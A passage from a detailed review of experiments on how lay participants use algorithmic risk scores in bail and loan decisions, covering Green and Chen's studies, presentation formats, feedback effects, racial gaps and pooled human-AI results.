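The type of answer participants gave explains some of the difference between an influence of 0.61 and a change in only 7.6% of answers. A participant who thinks a defendant's risk is 80%, sees a score of 40% and moves six tenths of the way towards it ends up at 56%. The estimate has changed a lot, but the answer to "will he reoffend?" is still yes. Fogliato and colleagues asked the same people for both kinds of answer. On average, participants moved their percentages 37% of the way to the algorithm's, but changed only 10% of their yes/no answers. A researcher who recorded only the yes/no answers would conclude that participants had largely ignored the score.

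Agudo and colleagues suggest two other reasons why Grgić-Hlača's participants changed their answers so little. The participants knew the program was wrong about a third of the time, and they had committed to an answer before they saw its prediction. In their own experiments, Agudo and colleagues asked lay people to judge defendants' guilt from witness testimony, with advice from a fictitious AI system that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it before giving their own judgment. Low reliance in one experiment is therefore not a sign that people will generally resist bad advice.

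Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also tried to make people use the advice more. They ran further versions of the experiment with 20 new participants in each:

- Some participants learned the true outcome after every case. They did not follow the advice more often, even when the researchers arranged the cases so that the program was mostly right at the start.
- Some gained 20 pence for every correct answer and lost 20 pence for every wrong one. This had no effect on how often they changed their answers, and their accuracy was 59.6%.
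- Some lost more for one kind of error than for the other. They made fewer of the costly errors and more of the cheap ones, but were no more accurate overall.
- Some earned money for agreeing with the program. They changed more answers, and those who faced the larger penalty for wrongly departing from it reached 64.5%, the best result of any version.

With only 20 people in each version, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of feedback, so their null result is not firm evidence that feedback is useless. Paying for accuracy did not make people who already wanted to be right more accurate, which suggests that lack of effort was not the main problem. Only paying them to defer to the program helped, and that reduces the reviewer's role instead of improving it.

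### Intervening in the wrong places

Supporters of human review often accept that people are less accurate than algorithms on average, but expect them to catch the worst mistakes. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested this with 292 people in Zurich, mostly students. In a task unrelated to courts, participants read profiles of American high school students, with facts such as family background and favourite subject, and predicted how each had ranked in a national maths test. They received a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers chose almost identical recommendations from the two sources and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average.

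For 108 participants, the recommendation automatically became their prediction. The other 184 could change it, and did so in 63% of cases. Their changes made predictions slightly worse, and their final predictions missed the student's true rank by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the group that could not change the recommendation.

Sele and Chugunova then looked at the worst quarter of the recommendations, which were wrong by at least 26 percentiles. Participants changed 60% of these, by an average of 9.6 percentiles, and 64% of the others, by an average of 11.3. They therefore changed recommendations less often and by less where a correction would have helped most. This was true whether the recommendation came from the model or from a person, so it does not reflect a special trust in machines.

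The most likely explanation is that the profiles contained no sign of the large errors. The participants had the same facts as the model, so if a student's profile pointed to an average result and the student came near the top, the recommendation would have seemed sensible to them.

Participants still valued being able to intervene. When they could adjust the recommendation, they chose the model over the other person 7 percentage points more often and felt more confident in their final predictions. On a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they gave an average of 75 for how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions. Human review can make an algorithm more acceptable while making its results slightly worse.

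### Lay people and released defendants

All of these participants were lay people, and most worked fast. In the Pennsylvania experiment, participants spent a median of 10 seconds per case, after Fogliato and colleagues had excluded about 900 of 1,438 people for failing attention checks. But slower participants were only slightly more accurate, and most of that difference came from a few people who had rushed through the survey.

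Green and Chen point out that judges know more about pretrial risk than lay participants do, and usually know more about the tool. This knowledge could make their overrides better, but also more frequent. Experts tend to take advice less readily than amateurs, and in a survey that Green and Chen cite, fewer than 10% of judges thought that a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. Race might also matter more in court, where a judge sees the defendant's face and name, than in the experiment, where it was one word in a paragraph. Experiments with professionals are needed to test whether they respond to scores as lay people do. Green and Chen describe Mechanical Turk studies as a way to diagnose possible problems, not a substitute for evaluating a tool where people use it.

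The defendants were not typical either. Green and Chen left out anyone whom a court had not released and, to protect privacy, anyone whose description did not match those of at least two others in the records. The privacy rule removed defendants with an unusual combination of age, charge and criminal record. An algorithm has the fewest similar cases to learn from when it assesses such defendants, and a reviewer might have the most reason to override it.

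## Experiments on how the score is presented, in pretrial and lending cases

Participants in Green and Chen's 2018 experiment chose how to use the algorithm's estimate. Some adjusted it, while others made up their own minds first. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes a March 2019 experiment that tested whether people use a score better when it is presented differently. The experiment made these two approaches separate conditions and added some remedies that reformers often propose.

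Green and Chen again recruited lay people on Mechanical Turk. Of these, 1,156 predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial, and 732 predicted whether borrowers would default. Each person read 40 profiles, drawn at random from 300, and estimated the risk in steps of ten percentage points. Green and Chen built the pretrial algorithm from the same Justice Department records as before, and the loan algorithm from 206,913 loans issued in 2015 through the lending company Lending Club. The average AUC was 0.66 for the pretrial algorithm and 0.71 for the loan algorithm.

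As in 2018, the profiles gave participants almost nothing that the algorithm lacked: only race and gender for defendants, and nothing extra for borrowers.

### What participants saw

Green and Chen randomly assigned each participant to one of six conditions:

- With no score, participants read the profile and gave their estimate.
- With the score shown, they read the profile with the algorithm's percentage beside it. This is how courts commonly present a score.
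- With the score pre-filled, the answer form opened with the algorithm's percentage already selected, and participants could change it. Some agencies work in a similar way, treating the score as the normal outcome and asking judges to justify any override.
- When predicting first, participants estimated the risk from the profile alone, then saw the score for the same person and answered again.
- With an explanation, they saw the score and a list of the facts that had pushed it notably up or down. Green and Chen hoped this would stop people from counting a criminal record twice.
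- With outcome feedback, they saw the score, gave their estimate and then learned what the person had actually done.

The researchers set tests of accuracy, reliability and fairness. People pass the accuracy test if they predict better with the algorithm than without it. They pass the reliability test if they correctly judge their own accuracy and the algorithm's, and rely on the algorithm more when it is right (calibrated reliance). They pass the fairness test if they respond to the score in the same way whatever the race or gender of the person being assessed.

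### Small gains in accuracy

The table gives the average Brier scores, with 1 as the best possible.

| Arrangement | Pretrial | Loans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score shown | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own prediction first, then the score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Score and outcome feedback | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Answering 30% for everyone (calculated) | 0.781 | 0.806 |

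Showing participants the score helped in both settings, and having them make their own prediction first helped slightly more. Neither pre-filling the answer nor explaining the score made a significant difference compared with just showing it. People did worse than the algorithm in every condition. The conditions in which participants most often gave exactly the algorithm's answer also tended to have the best average performance, so the presentations that helped seem to have done so largely by getting people to copy the algorithm more often.

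The last row is calculated from the samples that Green and Chen describe, not measured in the experiment. In those samples, 32.3% of defendants missed court or were arrested again and 26.0% of borrowers defaulted, so answering 30% for everyone earns about 0.781 for defendants and 0.806 for borrowers.

Someone who answered 30% all forty times without reading a profile would therefore have done about as well as the people who predicted first in the pretrial setting, and better than the people who simply saw the score in either setting. Knowing only the average risk closes much of the gap between unaided participants and the algorithm, 0.031 of 0.053 in the pretrial setting and 0.049 of 0.066 in the loan setting.

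The differences between presentations are smaller still. Predicting first beat simply seeing the score by 0.008 in the pretrial setting and 0.011 in lending. Both differences were statistically significant at the 5% level but amount to only 3% and 5% of a standard deviation. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $2 for accurate predictions. In the pretrial setting, predicting first was worth about $1.56, seeing the score about $1.55 and copying the algorithm about $1.61.

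Green and Chen put more weight on these differences. They estimate that moving from the worst presentation to the best had the same effect as making the algorithm 3.4% more accurate in the pretrial setting and 4.3% more accurate in the loan setting. But most of that difference comes from the harm that feedback did. Predicting first had the same effect as making the algorithm only 0.9% and 1.4% more accurate, respectively.

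### Why outcome feedback hurt

In the pretrial setting, participants who were told what happened to people after each prediction did no better than participants who never saw a risk score. In the loan setting, participants who got this feedback gained less than half as much from the score as others did. Courts often treat training as essential to using a risk score well, and this feedback is an obvious form of training.

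The harm from feedback began after the first case. In the pretrial setting, 42.9% of participants in the feedback condition gave exactly the algorithm's answer to the first case, but the rate averaged 26.4% over the remaining 39 cases. Their answers shifted towards 0% and 100%. Answers of 0% became 1.8 times as common in the pretrial setting and 2.8 times as common in the loan setting.

Feedback on a single case is always a yes or a no, and many participants began to answer as if the risk were either 0% or 100%. If a participant gives the man from the earlier example a 40% risk and then learns that he came to court and was not arrested, 40% is still the better answer for defendants like him. Four in ten of them will miss court or be arrested, so answering 0% for all of them lowers the average reward from 0.76 to 0.60.

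Lin and colleagues had found the opposite in the Broward County experiment, where feedback made people more accurate, especially at predicting violent crime. Part of the reason may be that they counted any estimate above 50% as a prediction of reoffending, so moving from 20% to 0% did not lower a participant's accuracy. Their participants also had no score, so feedback taught them how common reoffending was, which Green and Chen's participants could learn from the score.

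If a court sent judges the outcomes of their cases, as Lin and colleagues suggest, it might avoid the problem by grouping the outcomes. For example, it could tell a judge that 11 of the 50 people she rated at 20% had missed court. None of these experiments tested that kind of feedback.

### What predicting first taught

People who predicted before seeing the score made better first guesses than people who never saw a score, although both groups had only the profile to go on at that point. First guesses averaged 0.772 in the pretrial setting, compared with 0.750 without a score, and 0.799 in the loan setting, compared with 0.757. Seeing the case's score then added only 0.010 and 0.014, respectively. Roughly 70% of the total improvement in the pretrial setting and 75% in the loan setting therefore came before participants saw that case's score.

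Green and Chen conclude that the algorithm's answers on earlier cases trained people to predict better on later ones. In the pretrial setting, people's first guesses improved over the 40 cases. In the loan setting, they improved sharply after the first case. One example is too little to teach anyone which borrowers are riskier, but it can show someone who expects half of all borrowers to default that the usual risk is much lower. This explanation fits the arithmetic on answering 30% for everyone, though the experiment did not separate learning the usual risk from learning which borrowers are riskier.

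If that is what happened, a court might get some of the benefit by telling reviewers how often defendants miss court. But Lin and colleagues' participants mostly ignored such a figure in their instructions, so reviewers may learn the rate better by seeing scores on real cases.

### Judging when to trust the score

Participants in every condition were unable to judge how accurate they or the algorithm had been. In the pretrial setting, more confident participants were no more accurate. In the loan setting, more confident participants were less accurate if they had seen a pre-filled score or made their own prediction first. Participants' ratings of the algorithm were either unrelated or negatively related to its accuracy on their 40 cases. In both settings, people who made their own prediction first rated the algorithm higher when it had done worse.

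As in 2018, most participants had little basis for rating the algorithm because they never learned any outcomes. The feedback group did learn them but still could not judge how well the algorithm performed.

Green and Chen tested whether reliance was calibrated, meaning that the score influenced people more on the cases where it turned out to be more accurate. They tested this in the five conditions with a score in each setting, which gave ten results. Reliance was calibrated in only one, the loan setting with explanations. In three pretrial conditions, including the one with explanations, the score influenced people more where it was less accurate. The other six results showed no relationship. Explanations of the same design were thus linked to calibrated reliance in the loan setting and the reverse in the pretrial setting, so the one positive result is hard to rely on.

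The test is also hard to interpret because an algorithm looks more accurate when it gives low estimates, even if it makes no avoidable mistakes. A calibrated algorithm's average Brier score is 0.91 when it estimates a 10% risk and 0.75 when it estimates a 50% risk. Participants who believed high risk scores more readily than low ones would therefore show badly calibrated reliance on this test, whether or not they were good at spotting errors.

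### The racial gap in influence

The loan records did not include race, so Green and Chen could apply the fairness test only to the pretrial setting. They found disparate interactions in every condition. When participants simply saw a score higher than the unaided estimate, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. This gap of 0.38 is much wider than the 0.14 gap in the 2018 experiment, so its true size is uncertain.

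Among people who predicted first, the gap was 0.07, which is 81.5% smaller. This comparison is less precise than it looks, because Green and Chen measured influence differently in the two conditions. They measured how far people who saw the score at once moved from the average estimate of people without a score, and how far people who predicted first moved from their own first guesses.

Suppose the average unaided estimate for a defendant is 30% and the score is 40%. A participant who first guesses 10%, then answers 25% after seeing the score, has moved halfway towards it, an influence of 0.5. Measured from the average of 30%, the same answer gives an influence of −0.5. Such differences largely cancel out over many participants. Averaging does not fix another problem, which is that the measure based on first guesses ignores any racial gap already present in them. A participant who had learned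 to start higher for Black defendants, then moved the same fraction of the way towards the score for everyone, would show no racial gap in influence.

Green and Chen's other measure avoids this problem because it compares the final answer with the score in every condition. People who simply saw the score deviated from it toward high risk by 2.3 points more for Black defendants than for white defendants. For people who predicted first, the difference was 0.6 points, 74% smaller and no longer statistically significant. Predicting first seems to make people respond more evenly to Black and white defendants. Feedback increased the difference to 4.1 points.

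Explanations that listed the facts already included in the score did not remove the difference. If participants had been counting the record twice only because they did not know the score included it, the explanations should have helped more.

### Explanations in newer experiments

Experiments from 2026 suggest that explanations mainly change how often people follow an algorithm's advice, although designers usually hope explanations will help reviewers spot the algorithm's errors. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants saw an AI prediction either alone or with an explanation written by a large language model. The explanations varied in how persuasive they were. Participants followed the predictions more often when they saw explanations, but their decisions were no more accurate.

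Without explanations, participants followed accurate predictions more often than inaccurate ones. With explanations, they followed both more often, and in some cases the increase was larger for inaccurate predictions.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But it found no evidence that the explanations helped people tell correct from incorrect advice. If advice is mostly right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise this measure.

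The kind of support that helps reviewers may also depend on the task, which would fit Green and Chen's different results for loans and pretrial release. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested several kinds of support and found that their effectiveness varied by task. An explanation that helps with loan decisions may therefore not help with bail decisions.

Another proposal is to show reviewers the algorithm's bias instead of its reasons. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 lay people, half Black and half white, to grant or deny parole in cases based on the Broward County records. Each participant judged 8 cases alone, 16 with a recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI system's supposed bias. The researchers made up the recommendations and charts so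 they could control how often the advice was right and how biased it appeared.

Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout, but the gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and on white candidates shrank from 26.6 percentage points without advice to 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with the charts. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer than unaided judgment.

The number of cases may explain the whole pattern. A participant with no bias who is right 60% of the time will still do better on one race than the other by luck, and the difference grows as the number of cases falls. Luck alone produces an average difference of about 27 points with 4 candidates of each race, about 19 with 8 of each, and about 14 with 16 of each. The observed differences are close to these figures or somewhat below them. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal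 numbers would not distort the results, but a trial with the same number of cases in each condition would be much more convincing.

### Making people think before they see the score

Having people predict first makes them think before they accept advice. Designers call such steps cognitive forcing functions, and other examples include checklists in aviation and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to consider why it might be wrong. People also tended to find the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome, so a judge with a full bail list might skip them.

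In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato and colleagues ran a second test of predicting first, on the Pennsylvania cases. Some participants saw the algorithm's estimate at once, and others gave their own before seeing it. They found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and found a difference that did not show in the averages.

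They separate the accuracy a reviewer loses by following the algorithm too often or too rarely overall from the accuracy lost by following it on the wrong cases. Suppose a reviewer and an algorithm disagree on 20 yes/no predictions, and the algorithm is right on 12 of them. A reviewer who always knew which to believe would follow it 12 times and get all 20 right. A reviewer who follows it only 10 times, but chooses those 10 perfectly, gets 18 right. One who follows it 10 times at random gets about 10 right, losing 2 cases by relying on it too little and about 8 by choosing badly.

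In the Pennsylvania data, people who predicted first came closer to the right overall level of reliance on the algorithm, but were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Most of the loss there came from choosing badly when to rely on the advice, and explanations did not significantly reduce it. Telling reviewers to increase or reduce their trust in an algorithm would address only the smaller part of the problem.

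In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested another approach, in which people don't have to judge the algorithm's advice. A person and an algorithm each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the algorithm's answer decides. The outcome is a majority vote between one algorithm and two people. The researchers tested this rule by combining recorded answers from earlier experiments, which included over 41,000 decisions on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos.

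The rule was more accurate than people given the algorithm's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points overall and by 5.8 points on the Pennsylvania rearrest cases. When the advice came with an explanation, the rule did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in 3. Those 3 all came from an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which unaided people did barely better than chance.

People kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the advice contradicted it, but when they were wrong and the advice was right, they adopted it only 34% of the time. The second person in the voting rule chose the algorithm's answer in 71% of the cases where it was right. That person also accepted more of its errors, but correct advice was much more common than incorrect advice.

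The vote needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases and does not necessarily beat the algorithm. In the Pennsylvania experiment, assisted participants were right about 58% of the time, so a 5.8-point improvement would bring them to about 63% or 64%, compared with about 67% for the algorithm alone.

### Pooled results

The failure to match the algorithm is common well beyond risk scores. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Green and Chen's 2019 study predates that period, so the pooled results are separate evidence. To compare experiments with different measures, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

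| Comparison | Hedges' g |
| --- | --- |
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone is better | 0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone is better | −0.54 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. By that comparison, the combination did worse on tasks that required a choice between fixed options, as risk prediction does (−0.27). It did better on tasks that required people to create something, such as a text or an image (0.19), though too few experiments covered these tasks to rule out chance.

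The last two rows matter most for risk assessment. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with its help, which was still below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. Lay people predicting pretrial risk are usually less accurate than the algorithm, like the people judging hotel reviews.

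Neither explanations nor information about the AI's confidence made a significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, used AI agents to find and screen studies and extract the numbers, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than the better of the two (−0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, as was dividing a task so that the person and the AI handled different parts.

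Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these links do not show that explanations caused the gains, because experiments that used explanations may have differed in other ways too. The 2024 result is more relevant to pretrial scores, because the 2026 analysis covers only generative AI, such as chatbots, and excludes simple predictive models like the ones behind most risk scores. Dividing the work is a more promising idea for courts, since the algorithm could estimate risk from the record while the judge looked for facts missing from it. However, only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance.

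In the 2026 analysis, participants from crowdsourcing platforms gained less from AI than other participants did, so the Mechanical Turk experiments may understate how much a score helps people who know the work.

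## Experiments that separate predicting risk from making the decision

Nearly all the participants described so far had to say how risky a person was, but a judge also has to decide what to do about that risk. Two judges may agree that a defendant has a 40% chance of missing court or being arrested again and still disagree about jail, because they weigh that risk differently against the defendant's liberty, job and family. An official who lends public money to poor households likewise has to weigh the risk of default against the good the loan would do.

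Courts usually adopt risk scores on the assumption that a score improves the judge's estimate of risk but leaves the judge to decide how much that risk should matter. In Government Technology's *Risk Assessment Algorithms Can Unfairly Impact Court Decisions*, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts explains that the tools only provide information and don't tell judges what to do with it. Green and Chen tested this assumption in an experiment they ran in 2020 and published in 2021. They suspected that seeing a numerical risk estimate makes people care more about risk.

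Comparing decisions made with and without a risk score cannot show whether the score changed a judge's estimate of risk or the cut-off at which he jails someone. Suppose a judge jails everyone whose risk he puts at 50% or more, and after seeing a score he jails a man he would otherwise have released. He may have raised his estimate of the man's risk from 40% to 60%, or he may have kept it at 40% and lowered his cut-off to 35%. Green and Chen cite an earlier experiment with this problem, in which 83 law students passed simulated sentences. Students who saw a risk score gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one, which either change could explain.

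### Different people for the two tasks

Green and Chen recruited lay people on Mechanical Turk in May 2020 and kept the 2,140 who passed their checks. Of these, 1,040 considered defendants awaiting trial and 1,100 considered applications for government home improvement loans. Participants read short profiles drawn from a set of 300 defendants or 300 applicants. Half of the participants also saw the algorithm's estimate of the risk, given as a percentage with no advice on what to do.

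About a quarter of the participants estimated risk for 40 people. The rest made yes/no decisions about 30 people, releasing or detaining a defendant, or approving or rejecting a loan. A tutorial explained to all participants that such decisions depend on more than risk.

Asking each person for both an estimate and a decision would have been simpler, and would have given the exact estimate behind each decision. But people who have just estimated the risk probably have it in mind when they decide, whether or not they see a score. That could have made the two groups behave alike and hidden the effect Green and Chen were looking for.

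Green and Chen therefore had to infer how risky the deciders thought each defendant was. When a participant made a decision without seeing the score, they took the perceived risk to be the average estimate from other participants who had judged the same defendant without the score. For participants who saw the score, they used the average estimate from others who had also seen it. About 18 people estimated each defendant's risk in each condition, and their answers had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, so the averages were uncertain by about 5 points.

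Green and Chen then fitted two curves, one with the score and one without, showing how the chance of detention or rejection rises with perceived risk. If the score only improves people's estimates, the two curves should be the same. People who believe a defendant's risk is 30% should detain him equally often, whether or not they saw the score.

### Safer applicants, as many rejections

| | Pretrial, no score | Pretrial, score shown | Loans, no score | Loans, score shown |
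| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average estimated risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Brier score of the estimates (1 is best) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Detained or rejected | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |

The score made estimates more accurate in both settings, as it had in earlier experiments. In the pretrial setting, it also reduced detention from 38.7% to 35.9% for white defendants and from 47.7% to 45.5% for Black defendants. By these averages, the gap between the two groups grew from 9.0 to 9.6 percentage points. Green and Chen also report a larger increase, from 8.8 to 10.4 points, which does not match these averages.

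Some of that difference may arise because the score corrected participants' overestimates of risk. Without the score, participants estimated white defendants' average risk at 38.4%, but only 30.6% of them missed court or were arrested again. For Black defendants, participants estimated 41.7%, and the actual rate was 39.2%. Accurate information should therefore have helped white defendants more, to the extent that arrest records measure risk.

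The loan results are more surprising because participants rejected slightly more applicants even though the score cut their risk estimates by more than a third. The lower estimates were closer to these borrowers' actual default rate of 15.3%. The increase in rejections could be due to chance.

### How the curves moved

In the pretrial setting, participants' detention decisions depended more strongly on perceived risk when they saw the score. As perceived risk rose from 30% to 40%, the chance that they detained a defendant rose from 21.8% to 39.8% with the score, and from about 28.1% to 41.6% without it. Each additional 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention (the chance of detention divided by the chance of release) by 2.39 with the score and by 1.82 without it.

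The table gives the fitted chances at four levels of perceived risk.

| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score shown | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, score shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 40% | 41.6% | 39.8% | 14.7% | 30.7% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

In the pretrial setting, participants who saw the score were more lenient than the others when they perceived a risk below about 42%, and harsher when they perceived a higher risk. In the loan setting, they were harsher at every level of perceived risk. When participants thought an applicant had a 30% risk of default, they rejected the application 8.7% of the time without the score and 18.8% of the time with it.

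Those two figures do not describe the same applicant, because the score lowered estimates by 14 points on average. Someone whom assisted participants put at 30% would usually have seemed riskier to unaided ones. It is more informative to follow an average applicant. Unaided participants put the risk at 38.5%, where their curve gives a 13.7% chance of rejection. Assisted participants put it at 24.3%, where their curve gives 13.8%. On Green and Chen's reading, the score made the applicant look much safer and also made participants more cautious, and the two effects cancelled out. (Both chances are below the observed 22% to 23% because the curves describe a typical participant and applicant, while strict participants and weak applications account for many of the rejections.)

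Participants did not report any such change. Those who had seen the score were less supportive of basing decisions on risk than those who had not. When Green and Chen asked participants to divide 100 points among four considerations, those deciding on loans gave likelihood of repayment about 39 points if they had seen the score and 41 if they had not, a difference that chance could explain. Green and Chen conclude that people were unaware of the shift, but the answers would look the same if participants' priorities had not shifted.

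### Whether people's priorities changed

The conclusion that people gave more weight to risk depends on the estimates accurately reflecting what the deciders believed. There are reasons to doubt this in both settings.

People rarely put a percentage on a loan applicant's risk, so someone who has to pick a number may type 40% for an applicant who seems only slightly risky. That person would learn to use lower numbers after seeing the scores, and in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, loan estimates improved sharply after participants had seen a single score. Participants who only made decisions never had to type a number. They may have thought the average applicant was fairly safe all along, in which case the score gave them little reason to approve more loans. Rejections would then stay level without anyone becoming more cautious.

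Green and Chen consider the possibility that the score affected the estimates more than it affected the deciders' beliefs. They rule this out because almost half of the applicants whose estimated risk had fallen were rejected more often when participants saw the score. They argue that this would require the score to have pushed the two groups of participants in opposite directions. But the same result would appear if the score had no effect on the deciders. Each applicant received only about 40 decisions in each arrangement, so by chance alone about half of the applicants would be rejected more often with the score.

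The deciders seem to have used the score to tell applicants apart, since rejection rates tended to fall, relative to other applicants, for those whose estimated risk the score lowered more. This doesn't suggest that the deciders had once believed the average risk was 38.5%. Yes/no answers can also lag behind changes in percentage estimates when the same person gives both, as they did in the Pennsylvania experiment in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*.

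In the pretrial setting, the average estimate barely changed, so this explanation is weak. The problem there is how much participants disagreed with one another. Suppose everyone detains a defendant when their own estimate is 50% or more, with or without the score. Seeing the score draws their estimates closer to the algorithm's figure, which reduces the standard deviation for each defendant from 25 points to 15. The chance of detention would then rise from 66% to 75% for a defendant with an average estimate of 60%, and fall from 21% to 9% for one with an average of 30%.

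The example produces the pattern Green and Chen found, with more leniency at low risk and more harshness at high risk, even though nobody in it has changed their cut-off. Green and Chen give one figure for how much the estimates varied, not separate figures for people with and without the score, so it is hard to say how much of the effect this explains.

They do discuss the related possibility that the score made people more confident in their estimates. They found no significant difference in reported confidence, and they add that greater confidence would have the same result, since risk would still count for more in who goes to jail. That is true for defendants. But the score's supporters want it to make reviewers agree more about the facts, not care less about liberty. Asking each decision-maker for one risk estimate after the final decision would have been a partial check that could not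 have influenced any earlier decision.

### The simulated effects

Green and Chen's two best-known figures are a racial gap in detention that is 1.9 percentage points wider and a loan rejection rate that is 8.3 points higher. Both come from simulations of what would have happened if the score had changed only people's risk estimates, not from direct comparisons between groups of participants.

To simulate this, Green and Chen fitted models to the experimental results and applied them to 4,375 other defendants and 4,231 other loan applicants. They paired the risk estimates made by people who had seen the score with the decision rule of people who had not, a combination that no participant experienced.

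For loans, the simulated rejection rate was 22.2% without a score, 14.9% if the score changed only the risk estimates, and 23.2% if it also changed the decision rule. The 8.3 points are the difference between the last two figures. Compared with having no score, rejections rose by only 1.0 point. The 14.9% is a fair benchmark only if people deciding without a score saw applicants as risky as the estimates implied. If they did not, the drop in rejections that they supposedly wasted was never available to them.

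In the pretrial simulation, the gap in detention between Black and white defendants was 5.6 points if the score changed only the estimates and 7.5 points if it also changed the decision rule. The change in the rule reduced detention by 3.0 points for Black defendants and 4.9 points for white defendants. It also reduced the share of harmless defendants whom participants detained, from 27.4% to 24.2%. An observer could reasonably prefer this uneven gain to no gain at all. The unevenness is expected if people weigh risk more heavily, because Black defendants in the sample had higher estimated risk and so benefited less from the greater leniency towards low-risk defendants.

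The statistical tests overstate the certainty of these figures. Green and Chen ran the simulation 1,000 times but kept the fitted models fixed, so the tests do not account for the chance that a different sample of participants or cases would have produced different models.

Green and Chen also compared two smaller pretrial trials, one with 240 participants in December 2019 and one with 250 in May 2020, to check whether the pandemic had affected behaviour. Both used the same 100 defendants, and the detention rates for each defendant were almost the same in the two trials (a correlation of 0.97). This is good evidence that the behaviour is repeatable, but it does not help explain it, because both trials inferred the deciders' beliefs in the same way. No independent team seems to have repeated the design.

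### Whether the decisions got worse

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call a decision bad only if participants had enough information to work out the best one, including how the researchers would score each outcome. Of 39 studies that found fault with how people made AI-assisted decisions, only 10 gave participants this information in at least one version of the experiment.

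Green and Chen paid the participants who made estimates a bonus based on the Brier score, so they knew what counted as a good answer. Those who made decisions received a flat $3. The tutorial described the competing considerations, but participants had no way of knowing how many missed court dates were as bad as one needless detention. By the standard of Hullman and colleagues, the experiment can show that the risk score changed decisions, because Green and Chen assigned it at random, but it can't show that the decisions got worse.

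Green and Chen partly accept this, and put "accuracy" in quotation marks when they apply it to decisions. Their main objection is that a score could shift the balance between safety and liberty without any public debate. That objection holds even if the new balance is better, but it requires that the balance has shifted.

### Why a score might change the decision itself

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) offers a possible reason for such a shift. In its model, a reviewer who goes against the algorithm and is wrong faces an extra personal penalty, such as criticism or an audit.

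Suppose that jailing a harmless defendant and releasing one who reoffends are equally bad, with a loss of 1 each. The judge should then jail anyone whose risk of reoffending is above 50%. If the algorithm recommends jail, and the judge would suffer an extra loss of 1 for releasing a defendant who reoffends, the cut-off falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1), or 33%. If the algorithm recommends release, and the judge would suffer the same extra loss for jailing a harmless defendant, the cut-off rises to 67%. The recommendation can therefore change the judge's decision without changing the judge's estimate of the defendant's risk.

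The model matches the pretrial results, where participants with the score were harsher on high-risk defendants and more lenient on low-risk ones. It fits the loan results less well, since participants there became harsher even towards applicants they thought safe. Nobody would have blamed these Mechanical Turk workers for an unpaid loan, and the score came without a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest that, even without outside blame, people may feel a loss more keenly when they have departed from a default option. They propose withholding the score in borderline cases, where it adds least and the judge's private information matters most.

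Evidence from judges is limited. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues asked eight judges to think aloud about bail cases. One said he accepted the tool's lowest and highest ratings but studied the file for those in between. The researchers call this consistent with the 2020 experiment, although it shows when the judge trusts the tool, not how much weight he gives to risk.

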